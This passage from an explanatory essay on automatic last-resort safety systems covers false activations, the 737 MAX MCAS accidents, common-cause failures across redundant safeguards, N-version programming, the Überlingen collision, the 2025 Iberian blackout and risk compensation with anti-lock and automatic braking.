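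The figures in the example are invented but close to real ones. LeClair and colleagues propose a target of no more than one nuisance activation per 1,000 hours for light aircraft cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountainous terrain, and would allow up to one every ten hours in continuous low flying. The FAA's baseline for fatal accidents in US general aviation, which is mostly private and instructional flying, is 0.98 per 100,000 hours. Hook and colleagues cite an estimate that ground collision avoidance could prevent up to 26.2% of these accidents, or about 0.26 per 100,000 hours. At one nuisance activation per 1,000 hours, only about one activation in 400 would prevent a fatal accident.

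Pilots and drivers may react differently to a false activation depending on its cause. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish false alarms, which seem random and which the driver can't explain, from unnecessary alarms, which the software triggers in situations the driver doesn't consider dangerous. LeClair and colleagues similarly distinguish *nuisance* activations, which occur when a system works as designed, from *erroneous* ones, which come from a fault such as a mistake in the terrain map. Engineers can reduce nuisance activations by adjusting the trigger, but this helps little when the trigger is using incorrect data.

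### Light aircraft, airliners and cars

Hook and colleagues tested software that protected the aircraft in 98.45% of more than 60,000 simulated flights towards terrain. To test the same software for nuisance activations, they ran it on 8,241 recorded flight segments by Cessna 172s around Van Nuys airport in California. It would have taken over at least once in 34% of them, with 6,757 activations in 3,377 hours, or two an hour. That is about 2,000 times the rate that LeClair and colleagues propose for cruising flight.

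Most of these activations came near runways, where every normal landing looks like an approaching collision with the ground. The software already ignored danger inside a rectangle around each runway, which in one month's data raised the share of segments without an activation from 40% to 66%. Many of the remaining activations occurred just outside the rectangles, often while student pilots practised landing and taking off again. The replay was imperfect, because the researchers had to reconstruct each aircraft's bank angle from its recorded track, the calculation left out wind, and position errors sometimes placed an aircraft beside the runway it was using. The researchers also judged some activations warranted, including several during practice emergency landings. But replay errors and warranted activations would have to account for nearly all the activations to bring the rate near the target.

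Hook and colleagues suggest having the system ignore danger within a set distance of a runway, which would remove many of the interruptions. It would also remove protection from pilots who fly into the ground on the approach. An F-16 pilot did so in December 2014, after lowering the landing gear had locked out Auto-GCAS. Light aircraft spend many of their low-altitude hours near airports, so the choice of distance matters a good deal.

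LeClair and colleagues had a better experience with another version of the NASA software. They report low nuisance over 53 flights, but those flights totaled only 61.3 hours. Even if there had been no nuisance activations, the 95% upper bound on their rate would be about one every 20 hours. Lowering that bound to one every 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours without a nuisance activation.

TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners and business jets, has produced far more data. Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, examined 36,689 resolution advisories recorded around Boston, New York, Philadelphia, Dallas and Southern California in 2008 and 2009. About 66% occurred when aircraft passed with 500 feet of vertical separation, which is normal and legal in the United States between an aircraft on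 an instrument flight plan and one flying visually. TCAS uses a vertical threshold of at least 600 feet, so it is bound to issue advisories in some of these encounters. Another 7% occurred when an aircraft was climbing or descending to level off 1,000 feet above or below another. TCAS had no data on the planned level-off, so it projected that the climb or descent would continue.

The International Civil Aviation Organization calls an advisory *unnecessary* if the system followed its specification but there was no risk of collision. By that definition, nearly three quarters of the advisories may have been unnecessary, although Olszta and Olson inferred this from the spacing between the aircraft and did not assess each encounter for risk. In 85% of these cases, the advisory required little or no change of flight path, because the crew only had to keep their vertical speed or reduce a climb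 or descent they were about to end anyway. The other 15%, roughly 4,000 advisories, required crews to climb or descend.

Olszta and Olson, whose work the FAA's TCAS programme sponsored, argue that even the mild advisories are useful, because two aircraft 500 feet apart have very little time if one starts moving towards the other's altitude. The argument seems right for an instruction to stay at the current altitude, which takes a few seconds of the crew's attention, but it would be much less convincing for a system that responded to every such encounter with a 5 g pull.

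Automatic emergency braking cannot respond as mildly once it applies the brakes, and a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. In February 2022, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of unexpected braking. By April 2024 it had widened the inquiry to nearly three million vehicles and had dozens of reports of crashes. Honda suggested that some customers had not understood the system's limits. If so, some of the braking was unnecessary in Lees and Lee's sense rather than faulty.

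Neither the complaints nor the crash reports give a rate of false activation, because many drivers never complain, others complain about justified braking, and NHTSA's totals don't include miles driven or useful activations. The agency's 2024 rule on emergency braking adds two direct tests. A car has to drive over a steel plate in the road, and then between two parked cars, without the system adding more than 0.25 g of braking. These tests can catch a design that regularly mistakes metal plates or parked cars for obstacles, but showing that false braking is rare would take a very large number of ordinary miles.

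### The 737 MAX accidents

The most serious recent case of false activation involved the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) of the Boeing 737 MAX. MCAS was meant to correct how the aircraft handled rather than to rescue it after the crew had failed, so it was not strictly a last-resort controller. But it was automatic, crews should hardly ever have needed it, and it could push the nose down.

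Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. At a high angle of attack, when the wing met the air at a steep angle, the engine housings produced extra lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity. This made the control column easier to pull as the nose rose, but certification rules require the pull force to keep increasing. MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It activated only when the flaps were up and the autopilot was off.

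The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. The pilots could stop and reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. MCAS would start again five seconds after they released the switches if the reading was still high. Each new activation could add to any movement the pilots had not fully reversed.

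On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to undo the nose-down movement, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people. A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the previous day. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they cut electrical power to the stabiliser and completed the flight.

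The manuals for MAX crews did not explain MCAS. Boeing assumed that pilots would treat an unwanted activation like any other runaway stabiliser, for which they already had a checklist, and respond within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. On the accident flights, crews had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting airspeed and altitude readings as well as the moving stabiliser.

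After the first crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and the FAA ordered operators to add the stabiliser procedure to their flight manuals. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 soon after take-off. Its crew did cut power to the stabiliser, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser back by hand. They restored power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

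The FAA cleared a modified aircraft to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than a set amount. It activates only once for each high angle of attack, and it moves the stabiliser only as far as the crew can counter with the control column alone. The FAA also required new training. The industry association GAMA (2023) reviewed the recommendations that followed and listed assumptions about flight crews and pilot response time among twelve topics that needed work.

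Comparing two sensors makes MCAS slightly less available but much less likely to activate falsely. Suppose each sensor has a one in 100,000 chance of reading falsely high in a given hour, and the two fail independently. With one sensor, MCAS would activate falsely about once every 100,000 hours. With two that must agree, both would have to read falsely high in the same hour, which has a one in ten billion chance. The chance that one of them is wrong, making MCAS unavailable, doubles to two in 100,000. This is clearly a good trade for a function so rarely needed.

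### When a false activation is worse than no system

LeClair and colleagues use a *risk ratio* to compare flying with a system and without it:

risk ratio = risk of collision with the system / risk of collision without it.

The numerator includes collisions that the system was not designed to prevent, tries but fails to prevent, or causes. A ratio above one means that people would be safer without the system. LeClair and colleagues cite the FAA's report on the return of the 737 MAX to support including collisions that the system causes.

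A simple version shows how harmful a false activation can be before the system is no longer worth having. If dangers arise at rate *r*, the system removes a share *d* of them, false activations occur at rate *f*, and a share *c* of those end in a crash, the system prevents more crashes than it causes only if

*c* × *f* < *d* × *r*.

In the earlier example, with one danger per 100,000 hours and one false activation per 1,000 hours, *c* has to stay below about 1%. For a TCAS instruction to hold the present vertical speed, *c* is probably far below that. It may also be low enough for unexpected braking on an empty road, but perhaps not in front of a lorry.

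The condition is harder to meet for erroneous activations. LeClair and colleagues propose that activations creating a risk of collision should occur no more than once per 100,000 hours in cruise and once per 10,000 hours near airports. They adapted these limits from TCAS. For a rough comparison, the preventable accidents discussed earlier occur at a rate of 0.26 per 100,000 hours. A system that only just met the cruise limit would therefore do more harm than good unless pilots kept at least three in four of these activations from becoming crashes. At the limit near airports, they would have to stop about 39 in 40, assuming the same accident rate applied there.

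LeClair and colleagues expect pilots to correct most erroneous activations in clear daylight if the cockpit gives a distinct alert and the manual includes a procedure. They rate the hazard as more serious in cloud, at night or close to the ground, where the pilot must first check other instruments to tell whether the system is wrong. They also want the system to suppress activations near airports. Boeing had also counted on pilots to recognise and correct a false activation in time. A proposed system therefore needs tests in which pilots face an unannounced false activation along with all the other alarms the same fault would cause.

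## How much does a backup add when other safeguards cover the same danger?

A backup adds only what it catches among the cases that earlier safeguards miss. Suppose that a fleet of aircraft meets 100 dangerous situations over its service life, and that pilots and warning systems resolve 90 of them. Engineers then propose an automatic backup that would have resolved 95 of the 100 on its own. It is tempting to conclude that it will also catch 95% of the ten that remain, but the results could easily look like this:

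| | Backup would succeed | Backup would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots and warnings succeed | 89 | 1 | 90 |
| Pilots and warnings fail | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The backup succeeds in 95 situations, but the pilots would have handled 89 of those anyway. It prevents accidents in the other six, and four accidents still happen. Its success rate is 95% overall but only 60% when the pilots would have failed, perhaps because a dive that starts very low leaves too little room for either the pilot or the backup to recover.

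A backup with a much worse overall record can be worth more. A device that acts only when the pilot is unconscious might resolve just 12 of the 100 situations, but if eight of those are among the ten that the pilots and warnings fail to resolve, it prevents eight accidents.

Any estimate of a backup's benefit therefore depends on which cases it includes. The Air Force Research Laboratory's estimate that Auto-GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions uses the right cases, because pilots and warnings had already failed to prevent those crashes. The 1,670 test recoveries are less informative, since an alert test pilot could presumably have flown most of them by hand. The right cases also change over time. If better training lets pilots resolve 95 of 100 situations instead of 90, the backup can help in only the remaining five, which are probably harder on average.

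### The arithmetic of shared causes

Engineers call each safeguard against a danger, human or automatic, a *protection layer*. If two layers each fail once in 100 demands, and they fail independently, both will fail together once in 10,000 demands. Shared causes of failure can make this happen far more often.

The usual correction is the *beta factor*, written β, which is the share of a layer's failures that come from a cause that disables the other layers too. If each layer fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is approximately

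β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

The first term covers failures from a shared cause, and the second covers coincidental failures. With *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the result is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about once in 925 demands. A double failure is therefore about 11 times as likely as it would be if the layers failed independently. The table extends the calculation to other values of β and to a third layer, assuming that a shared cause disables every layer.

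| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two layers fail together | Three layers fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | once in 10,000 | once in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | once in 5,050 | once in 9,900 |
| 0.05 | once in 1,700 | once in 2,000 |
| 0.1 | once in 925 | once in 1,000 |

When β, the share of a layer's failures that also disable the other layers, is 0.1, a third layer adds almost no protection. Reducing β to 0.01 helps much more, even with only two layers. But plants rarely have enough double failures to measure β, so engineers usually estimate it from checklists about how separate and how different the layers are.

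Shared causes of failure can be hard to spot. Primatech's *The Importance of Diversity for Redundant Safeguards*, a note from a process-safety consultancy, lists power supplies, flooding, corrosion and a mechanic who miscalibrates two detectors. Bao, Shorthill and Zhang (2020), in *Hazard analysis for identifying common cause failures of digital safety systems*, add two physically unconnected controllers that contain the same design fault. They warn that most redundant digital safety systems in nuclear plants use similar hardware platforms or software. In the F-16 crash of December 2014, lowering the landing gear handle, an ordinary pilot action, disabled both the automatic recovery and the spoken altitude warning.

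Even the timing of proof tests can link two layers. Take two idle systems like the one in the earlier proof-test example, with λ = 0.02 and yearly tests. Each fails one demand in 100 on average, so multiplying suggests a double failure once in 10,000 demands. But if technicians test both on the same day, both are at their best just after the test and at their worst just before the next one. The average chance of a double failure is then

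(λ*T*)² / 3,

where *T* is the time between tests, or about once in 7,500 demands. If the technicians test the two systems six months apart, one is always fairly fresh when the other is most doubtful. The average falls to 5(λ*T*)²/24, or once in 12,000, which is better than independence would give. Primatech recommends staggering maintenance in this way. It also makes it less likely that one technician will repeat the same mistake on both systems in a single visit.

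Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, derives the general result that similar components fail together more often than independence predicts whenever their failure probability varies with the conditions they share. Deliberately different components can in theory fail together less often than independence predicts, as happens here with the staggered tests.

### Rules for counting protection layers

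Process plants use *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA) to decide whether they have enough safeguards. Analysts estimate how often something starts a dangerous sequence, multiply that frequency by each layer's probability of failure on demand, and compare the result with the frequency they will tolerate. If a pump fails once in ten years and two layers each fail one time in ten, analysts would expect an accident once in 1,000 years. Adding a shutdown system that fails one time in 100 lowers the expected frequency to once in 100,000 years.

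Each extra layer divides the risk by ten or more, so analysts have an incentive to find one more. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety shutdown systems in the process industries, limits what they may count as a layer. Ed Marszal, who sits on a committee that develops the standard, explained the rules in a podcast for his consultancy, Kenexis. A layer must be designed for the specific danger and work independently of the other layers and of the event that started the trouble. It must also be possible to test and audit, and the plant has to protect it from tampering and control any changes to it.

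The standard is strictest about the *basic process control system*, the computer that runs the plant day to day. Analysts may credit a protection layer in that system with reducing the risk by at most a factor of ten. They may count no more than two such layers in any one accident sequence, or only one if a fault in the control system started the sequence.

Marszal's example is a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes overheat and can burst, releasing their contents into the fire. The control system can turn the burner down to a minimum flame when the flow drops. It can also sound an alarm when the tubes get too hot, so that an operator acts. If a pump outside the control system caused the loss of flow, the analyst may count both responses. If the control system's own flow loop caused it, the analyst may count only one, and probably has to choose the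 alarm, because the minimum-flame function relies on the same flow sensor that may have just failed.

The limit of two layers makes sense because the layers share a processor. Suppose each layer fails on one demand in ten and the processor causes one in 100 of those failures, so that it disables every layer on one demand in 1,000. Two layers then fail together about once in 93 demands, close to the once in 100 that the analyst claims. Three would fail together about once in 510, roughly twice as often as the claimed once in 1,000. Marszal reports the same pattern from more detailed analysis. Two layers that share only the processor can still reduce the risk a hundredfold if they have separate sensors, input cards, output cards and valves, but three can't reduce it a thousandfold.

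The standard also does not treat a "hot backup" controller as independent of the primary one. The backup takes over and keeps the plant running only when diagnostics detect that the primary has failed. If the fault goes undetected, the primary stays in charge. Both controllers may also run the same firmware.

A committee chose round numbers for the caps, and a good control system may well do better than one failure in ten. The caps still help guard against calculations in which each layer looks reliable on its own but nobody has checked what the layers have in common.

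### When separately written programs fail together

One way to avoid shared faults in software is *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately. The versions run side by side, and the system follows the majority. If each of three versions fails once in 1,000 demands, and they fail independently, a majority will be wrong about three times in a million demands, over 300 times less often than a single version.

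*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each wrote a simple anti-missile program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random test cases. They then ran all 27 on a million more and checked the answers against a 28th program that others had already tested heavily.

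Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 tests with more than one failure.

The table of joint failures shows that a less reliable program can add more as a backup. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 tests. Program 20, from California, was right on 99.9% of the million tests but failed on every one of those 323, so it would have been worthless as a backup to program 8. Program 22 was the least reliable of all, with 9,656 failures, about ten times as many as program 20, but it was right on 287 of the 323 and would have made a much better backup.

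The students had made similar mistakes without talking to each other. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but failed in borderline cases because of the rounding in this program. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student accounted for an angle of zero but forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. The student with the most real-time programming experience, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several of the shared faults.

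Knight and Leveson acknowledge that their experiment has limits. It used one problem and short programs, of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. They also counted an error in any of 241 results as a failure, although only the launch decision would matter in service. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, suggests that the problem may have been close to a worst case. Its logic combined many conditions, so the other conditions often masked an error in one of them. When they stopped masking such errors, they did so in every program at once. Bishop estimates that this masking could make joint failures ten or even a hundred times as frequent as they would be if the programs failed independently.

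### Why hard cases defeat several versions

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had a mathematical explanation for joint failures that needs neither contact between teams nor a faulty specification. In their model, every possible demand has a difficulty θ, the chance that a program written by a randomly chosen team will fail on it. Two teams working separately both fail on that demand with probability θ². Averaged over all demands, the chance that both fail is

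average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance is zero only if every demand is equally difficult, and otherwise it makes joint failures more likely. Suppose nine demands in ten are so easy that no program fails on them, and each program fails on one in ten of the rest. Each program then fails once in 100 demands overall. Two programs both fail on one in 100 of the hard demands, or once in 1,000 demands overall, which is ten times as often as independence predicts.

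Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to teams that use different methods. A demand can now have one difficulty, θ_A, for programs written by method A, and another, θ_B, for those written by method B. The chance that one program of each kind fails is

average of θ_A × average of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. A tenth of the demands may also be hard for method B. If these are the same demands that are hard for method A, the two programs again fail together once in 1,000 demands. If the two hard tenths overlap only as much as chance would produce, the programs fail together once in 10,000 demands, the same as under independence. If the hard tenths don't overlap at all, the programs never fail together.

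This is why having two teams work separately is a weaker safeguard than requiring them to use different algorithms, measurements or physical principles. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls this requirement *forced* diversity. It doesn't guarantee that the two layers will have different weaknesses, because methods that look different can still struggle with the same demands, and nobody can observe θ_A and θ_B directly. But a designer can at least ask which situations are hard for the first layer and choose a second that handles them easily.

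In the experiments that Bishop reviews, diversity brought modest gains. In a NASA project on inertial guidance, groups of three versions failed on average a quarter as often as a single version. Results varied widely. More than half of the groups masked every failure, but one in ten improved on a single version by 20% or less. In a later flight-control experiment with better programs, the average improvement was about 13-fold.

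The specification was often the weak point. In a German experiment with a reactor shutdown program, specification faults made up 12 of the 104 faults at first and 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing removed most of the individual mistakes, but a program that correctly implements a wrong specification will pass tests based on that specification. If the specification for a last-resort controller disables it during landing, all three versions would have the same gap.

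Language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to write, which has renewed interest in N-version programming, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes. The Eckhardt and Lee model still applies, so the value of these versions depends on whether they fail on different demands.

Two versions can't form a majority, but they can still be useful if there is something safe to do when they disagree. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that responded by turning the signals red, and an Airbus A310 flap controller that disconnected itself and left the aircraft to its backup procedures. MCAS on the 737 MAX now also stays off when its two sensors disagree. An aircraft about to hit the ground has no similarly safe option, so if two versions of a recovery system disagree at that moment, doing nothing may be the more dangerous choice.

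### Ground warnings and automatic pull-ups

Overlapping safeguards add more protection when each depends on different conditions to work. A ground warning depends on the pilot's response. An automatic pull-up can save an unconscious pilot, but it needs working flight controls, an active system and enough height. If a fault or the pilot has disabled the automatic system, the warning may be the only safeguard left.

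The overlap between the warning system and the automatic pull-up shrinks if both take their position from the same navigation system or use the same terrain map. A mountain missing from the map would trigger neither a warning nor a pull-up. A radar altimeter like the one in the first Auto-GCAS is a poor primary sensor for a fast jet, but it measures height above the actual ground, so it could still reveal an error in the map.

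These two layers rarely conflict, because both call for movement away from the ground. Layers that can call for opposite movements need a rule for resolving the conflict.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The Zurich air traffic controller responsible for both was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled the visual alert that would normally have warned him of the conflict.

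The air traffic controller noticed the danger less than a minute before the two aircraft would collide and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the collision avoidance system on both aircraft, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend and continued when the controller repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended until they collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board, most of them children.

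Either safeguard alone would probably have prevented the collision. Without TCAS, the Tupolev would have descended beneath the Boeing. If the controller had said nothing, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. The planes collided because the safeguards gave conflicting instructions and each crew followed a different one. Multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities, as in the beta-factor calculation, would have missed this danger because both were working when they gave their instructions.

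The controller had no display showing the TCAS instructions, and TCAS could not take his instructions into account. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio only about 13 seconds before the collision, while he was dealing with another aircraft. The German investigators blamed the late detection of the conflict and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending against the TCAS instruction. They also found the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory.

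In January 2001, before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS advisory to climb. Sudden evasive manoeuvres injured about 100 people. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller. A controller who learns of an advisory must stop giving that aircraft instructions until the crew reports that the conflict is over. This gives priority to TCAS, which coordinates both aircraft and updates its information every second.

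### Combining air and ground collision avoidance

Two automatic systems can also conflict. Descending may be the quickest way to avoid another aircraft, but it is dangerous if there is a mountain below. Airliner designers have mostly handled this with fixed priorities. Below about 1,100 feet above the ground, TCAS stops issuing instructions to descend, and below about 1,000 feet it stops issuing any climb or descent instructions. If the ground proximity warning sounds, it takes precedence, and TCAS only alerts pilots to traffic.

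Fighters need closer integration because they fly low and in formation, and because the automated system itself moves the controls. The Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners have combined Auto-GCAS with an automatic system for avoiding other aircraft to create Auto ICAS. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes it as the first fully automatic system to guard a combat aircraft against collisions with both the ground and other aircraft.

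If two separate systems sent commands to the same flight controls, one might start a dive to avoid another aircraft and the second might interrupt it with a pull-up, leaving the plane in that aircraft's path. An integrated design can prevent this by checking for both terrain and other aircraft before it commands anything. The software predicts the path of each escape manoeuvre, discards any that would touch the terrain, and chooses the remaining path that passes farthest from the other aircraft.

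Engineers have to decide in advance which danger takes priority when no path avoids both the ground and another aircraft. There is a good argument for avoiding the ground first, because terrain won't move, but the other aircraft may turn away or the predicted collision may turn out to be a near miss. The argument is weaker if the terrain prediction includes a large safety margin, because the aircraft could use some of that margin to avoid the collision. The software should therefore treat the margin differently from the ground itself, since reducing the margin is better than hitting another aircraft.

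### The Iberian blackout of 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. An automatic last-resort controller activated but could not stop the collapse, because its designers had built it for a different danger.

When consumers draw more power than a grid's generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal 50 cycles per second. At set frequencies, relays automatically shed load, disconnecting blocks of consumers to restore the balance. The Iberian blackout began with high voltage instead. Voltage depends largely on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth through the grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded transmission lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, and generators can absorb it, which lowers the voltage.

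ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, gives the sequence:

1. At 12:32:57, generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada. They had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose.
2. At 12:33:16, a further 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, and a second later another 928 megawatts in several provinces. Each loss pushed the voltage higher, and high voltage made more generators disconnect.
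3. By 12:33:19, so much generation had gone that the frequency was falling, and Spain and Portugal were losing step with the rest of Europe.
4. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected.

Load shedding began in both countries as the frequency fell. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* reports that the frequency had dropped to 48 cycles per second by then. The panel concluded that the shedding could not stop the blackout because the underlying problem was overvoltage. The system operated without fault, but it responded to the falling frequency, which was a late consequence of the rising voltage. Cutting off consumers may have added to the overvoltage in places, since it leaves lines more lightly loaded, and the panel lists lightly loaded lines among the causes of the earlier voltage rise.

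The generators had their own last-resort controllers, which disconnected them when the voltage got too high. This protected each generator but removed equipment that had been helping to hold the voltage down, which made neighbouring generators more likely to disconnect too. The panel found that many of these protection settings did not follow the requirements or did not suit the wider grid. Spain also had little margin before generators began to disconnect, because it allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main transmission lines, compared with 420 in Portugal.

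Another safeguard had used up some of that room shortly before. Power had begun to oscillate across the European grid, and the French and Spanish operators had followed an agreed procedure to reduce the oscillations. The procedure worked but also raised the voltage, which stayed within limits at the time. The voltage had sometimes been low during the oscillations, so operators had disconnected some of the *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Operators had to reconnect the rest by hand, and the cascade was over before they could.

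Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and Portugal 5,900, all of the demand in both countries, and that restoration took 16 and 12 hours respectively. An analyst who had counted load shedding as another safeguard against any blackout would have overestimated its value here, because a safeguard has to be designed for the specific danger. The panel recommends updating the automatic defence plans to handle fast voltage changes, improving voltage control, and improving the protection settings for generators. It says the necessary technology already exists.

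## Does a backup make people less careful?

The calculations so far assume that people take the same risks with or without a backup. But a driver who trusts the brakes may follow the car ahead more closely, and a plant manager who trusts the shutdown system may run the process nearer its limit. Researchers call this *risk compensation*, in which people give up some of the added safety for speed, convenience or boldness.

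The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea that safeguards make people less careful famous in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that the American safety rules of the 1960s made car occupants more likely to survive a crash, but that motorists responded by driving more aggressively, which led to more crashes and more pedestrian deaths. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further with his theory of *risk homeostasis*, in which people adjust their behaviour to keep risk at the level they are willing to accept. A new safety device would then have no lasting effect on accidents unless it also changed that level.

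A lasting fall in total harm per mile driven or hour flown would count strongly against Wilde's theory. Its defenders could reply that people took their extra risks elsewhere, but unless they say where, no evidence could refute them. The milder claim, that people offset part of the benefit by taking more risks, is harder to test because accidents could fall even if it is true. Researchers have to observe behaviour, and preferably assign the device at random. Otherwise they may confuse two effects that Hoy et al. (2023) separate: people who value a safety device more are more likely to buy it, and the device may then change how they drive. If cautious drivers buy most of the cars with automatic brakes, those cars will crash less even if the brakes do nothing.

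Some safeguards are much easier to cancel out than others. Suppose that a safeguard would prevent a share *e* of accidents if nobody changed their behaviour, but that people respond by getting into dangerous situations more often, by a share *k*. The number of accidents is then

(1 + *k*) × (1 − *e*)

times what it was before, and the benefit disappears when *k* = *e* / (1 − *e*). For a device that prevents 10% of accidents, 11% more danger is enough. For one that prevents half, danger has to double. If Auto-GCAS prevents 98% of ground collisions, as the Air Force Research Laboratory estimates, pilots would have to get into trouble 50 times as often to cancel the benefit. The formula assumes that the safeguard handles the extra situations as well as the old ones. It would not do so if Auto-GCAS made pilots bolder on the approach to landing, when the system is locked out.

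### Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels turning during hard braking so that the driver can still steer. They only assist a driver who is already braking, so they are not full last-resort controllers, but the best-known experiment on risk compensation studied them. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) tested Wilde's prediction that the brakes would not reduce accidents. Munich taxi drivers received cars with or without anti-lock brakes at random, which avoided the bias that arises when drivers choose whether to buy them. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, then measured acceleration, driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

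The two groups had about the same number of accidents, but of different kinds. In *Target Risk* (1994), Wilde reports a total of 747 accidents and a slightly higher rate for the cars with anti-lock brakes, though the difference is small enough to be chance. Observers posing as ordinary passengers recorded sharper cornering and less accurate lane-keeping in those cars. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what the brakes could do in some conditions.

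Random assignment makes this strong evidence that drivers changed their behaviour, but the evidence that they cancelled the whole benefit is weaker. With 747 accidents split between two groups of equal size, chance alone can easily move the ratio between them by 14% either way. Researchers had predicted that anti-lock brakes would prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes in Germany, so the experiment could have missed a real benefit of about that size. The equation above also shows that a benefit this modest is easy to cancel.

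Wilde reports that in a fourth year, the taxi company made drivers pay part of the cost of repairs and threatened to dismiss those with especially bad records. Accidents then fell sharply, a result that may matter more than the original one. This wasn't a randomized experiment, so something else may have contributed, but the fall suggests that the drivers had been careless partly because someone else paid for the damage.

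### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking is a much closer match for a last-resort controller, and far more data exist on it. The largest study, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), comes from PARTS, a partnership between the US road safety regulator and carmakers. It combines equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Vehicles with automatic braking had 49.1% fewer crashes in which they hit the vehicle ahead. The reduction was 55.3% for such crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 41.8% for those with serious or fatal injuries. PARTS suggests that the most severe crashes more often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems were not built to handle.

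The analysts did not know how far each vehicle had travelled, so they used crashes in which another vehicle hit it from behind as a measure of exposure. In simplified form, the estimate is

reduction = 1 − (*S*₁ / *H*₁) / (*S*₀ / *H*₀),

where *S* counts the vehicles that struck the one ahead, *H* counts the vehicles hit from behind, and the subscripts mark vehicles with the system (1) and without it (0). The full analysis also adjusts for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

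This method could overstate the benefit, because a car that brakes abruptly may be hit from behind more often. If automatic braking raised the number of such hits by 10%, *H*₁ would overstate how much those cars were on the road, and the true reduction in striking crashes would be 44% instead of 49%. The system would have to nearly double the number of hits from behind to account for the entire 49% reduction.

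The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by US insurers, avoided this problem by calculating crashes per registered vehicle. It found that pickup trucks with automatic braking had 43% fewer rear-end crashes in 25 states between 2017 and 2020, according to F&I Magazine's *Automatic brakes cut crashes, studies say*. The choice of measure therefore can't account for most of the benefit, although buyers of equipped trucks may differ from other buyers.

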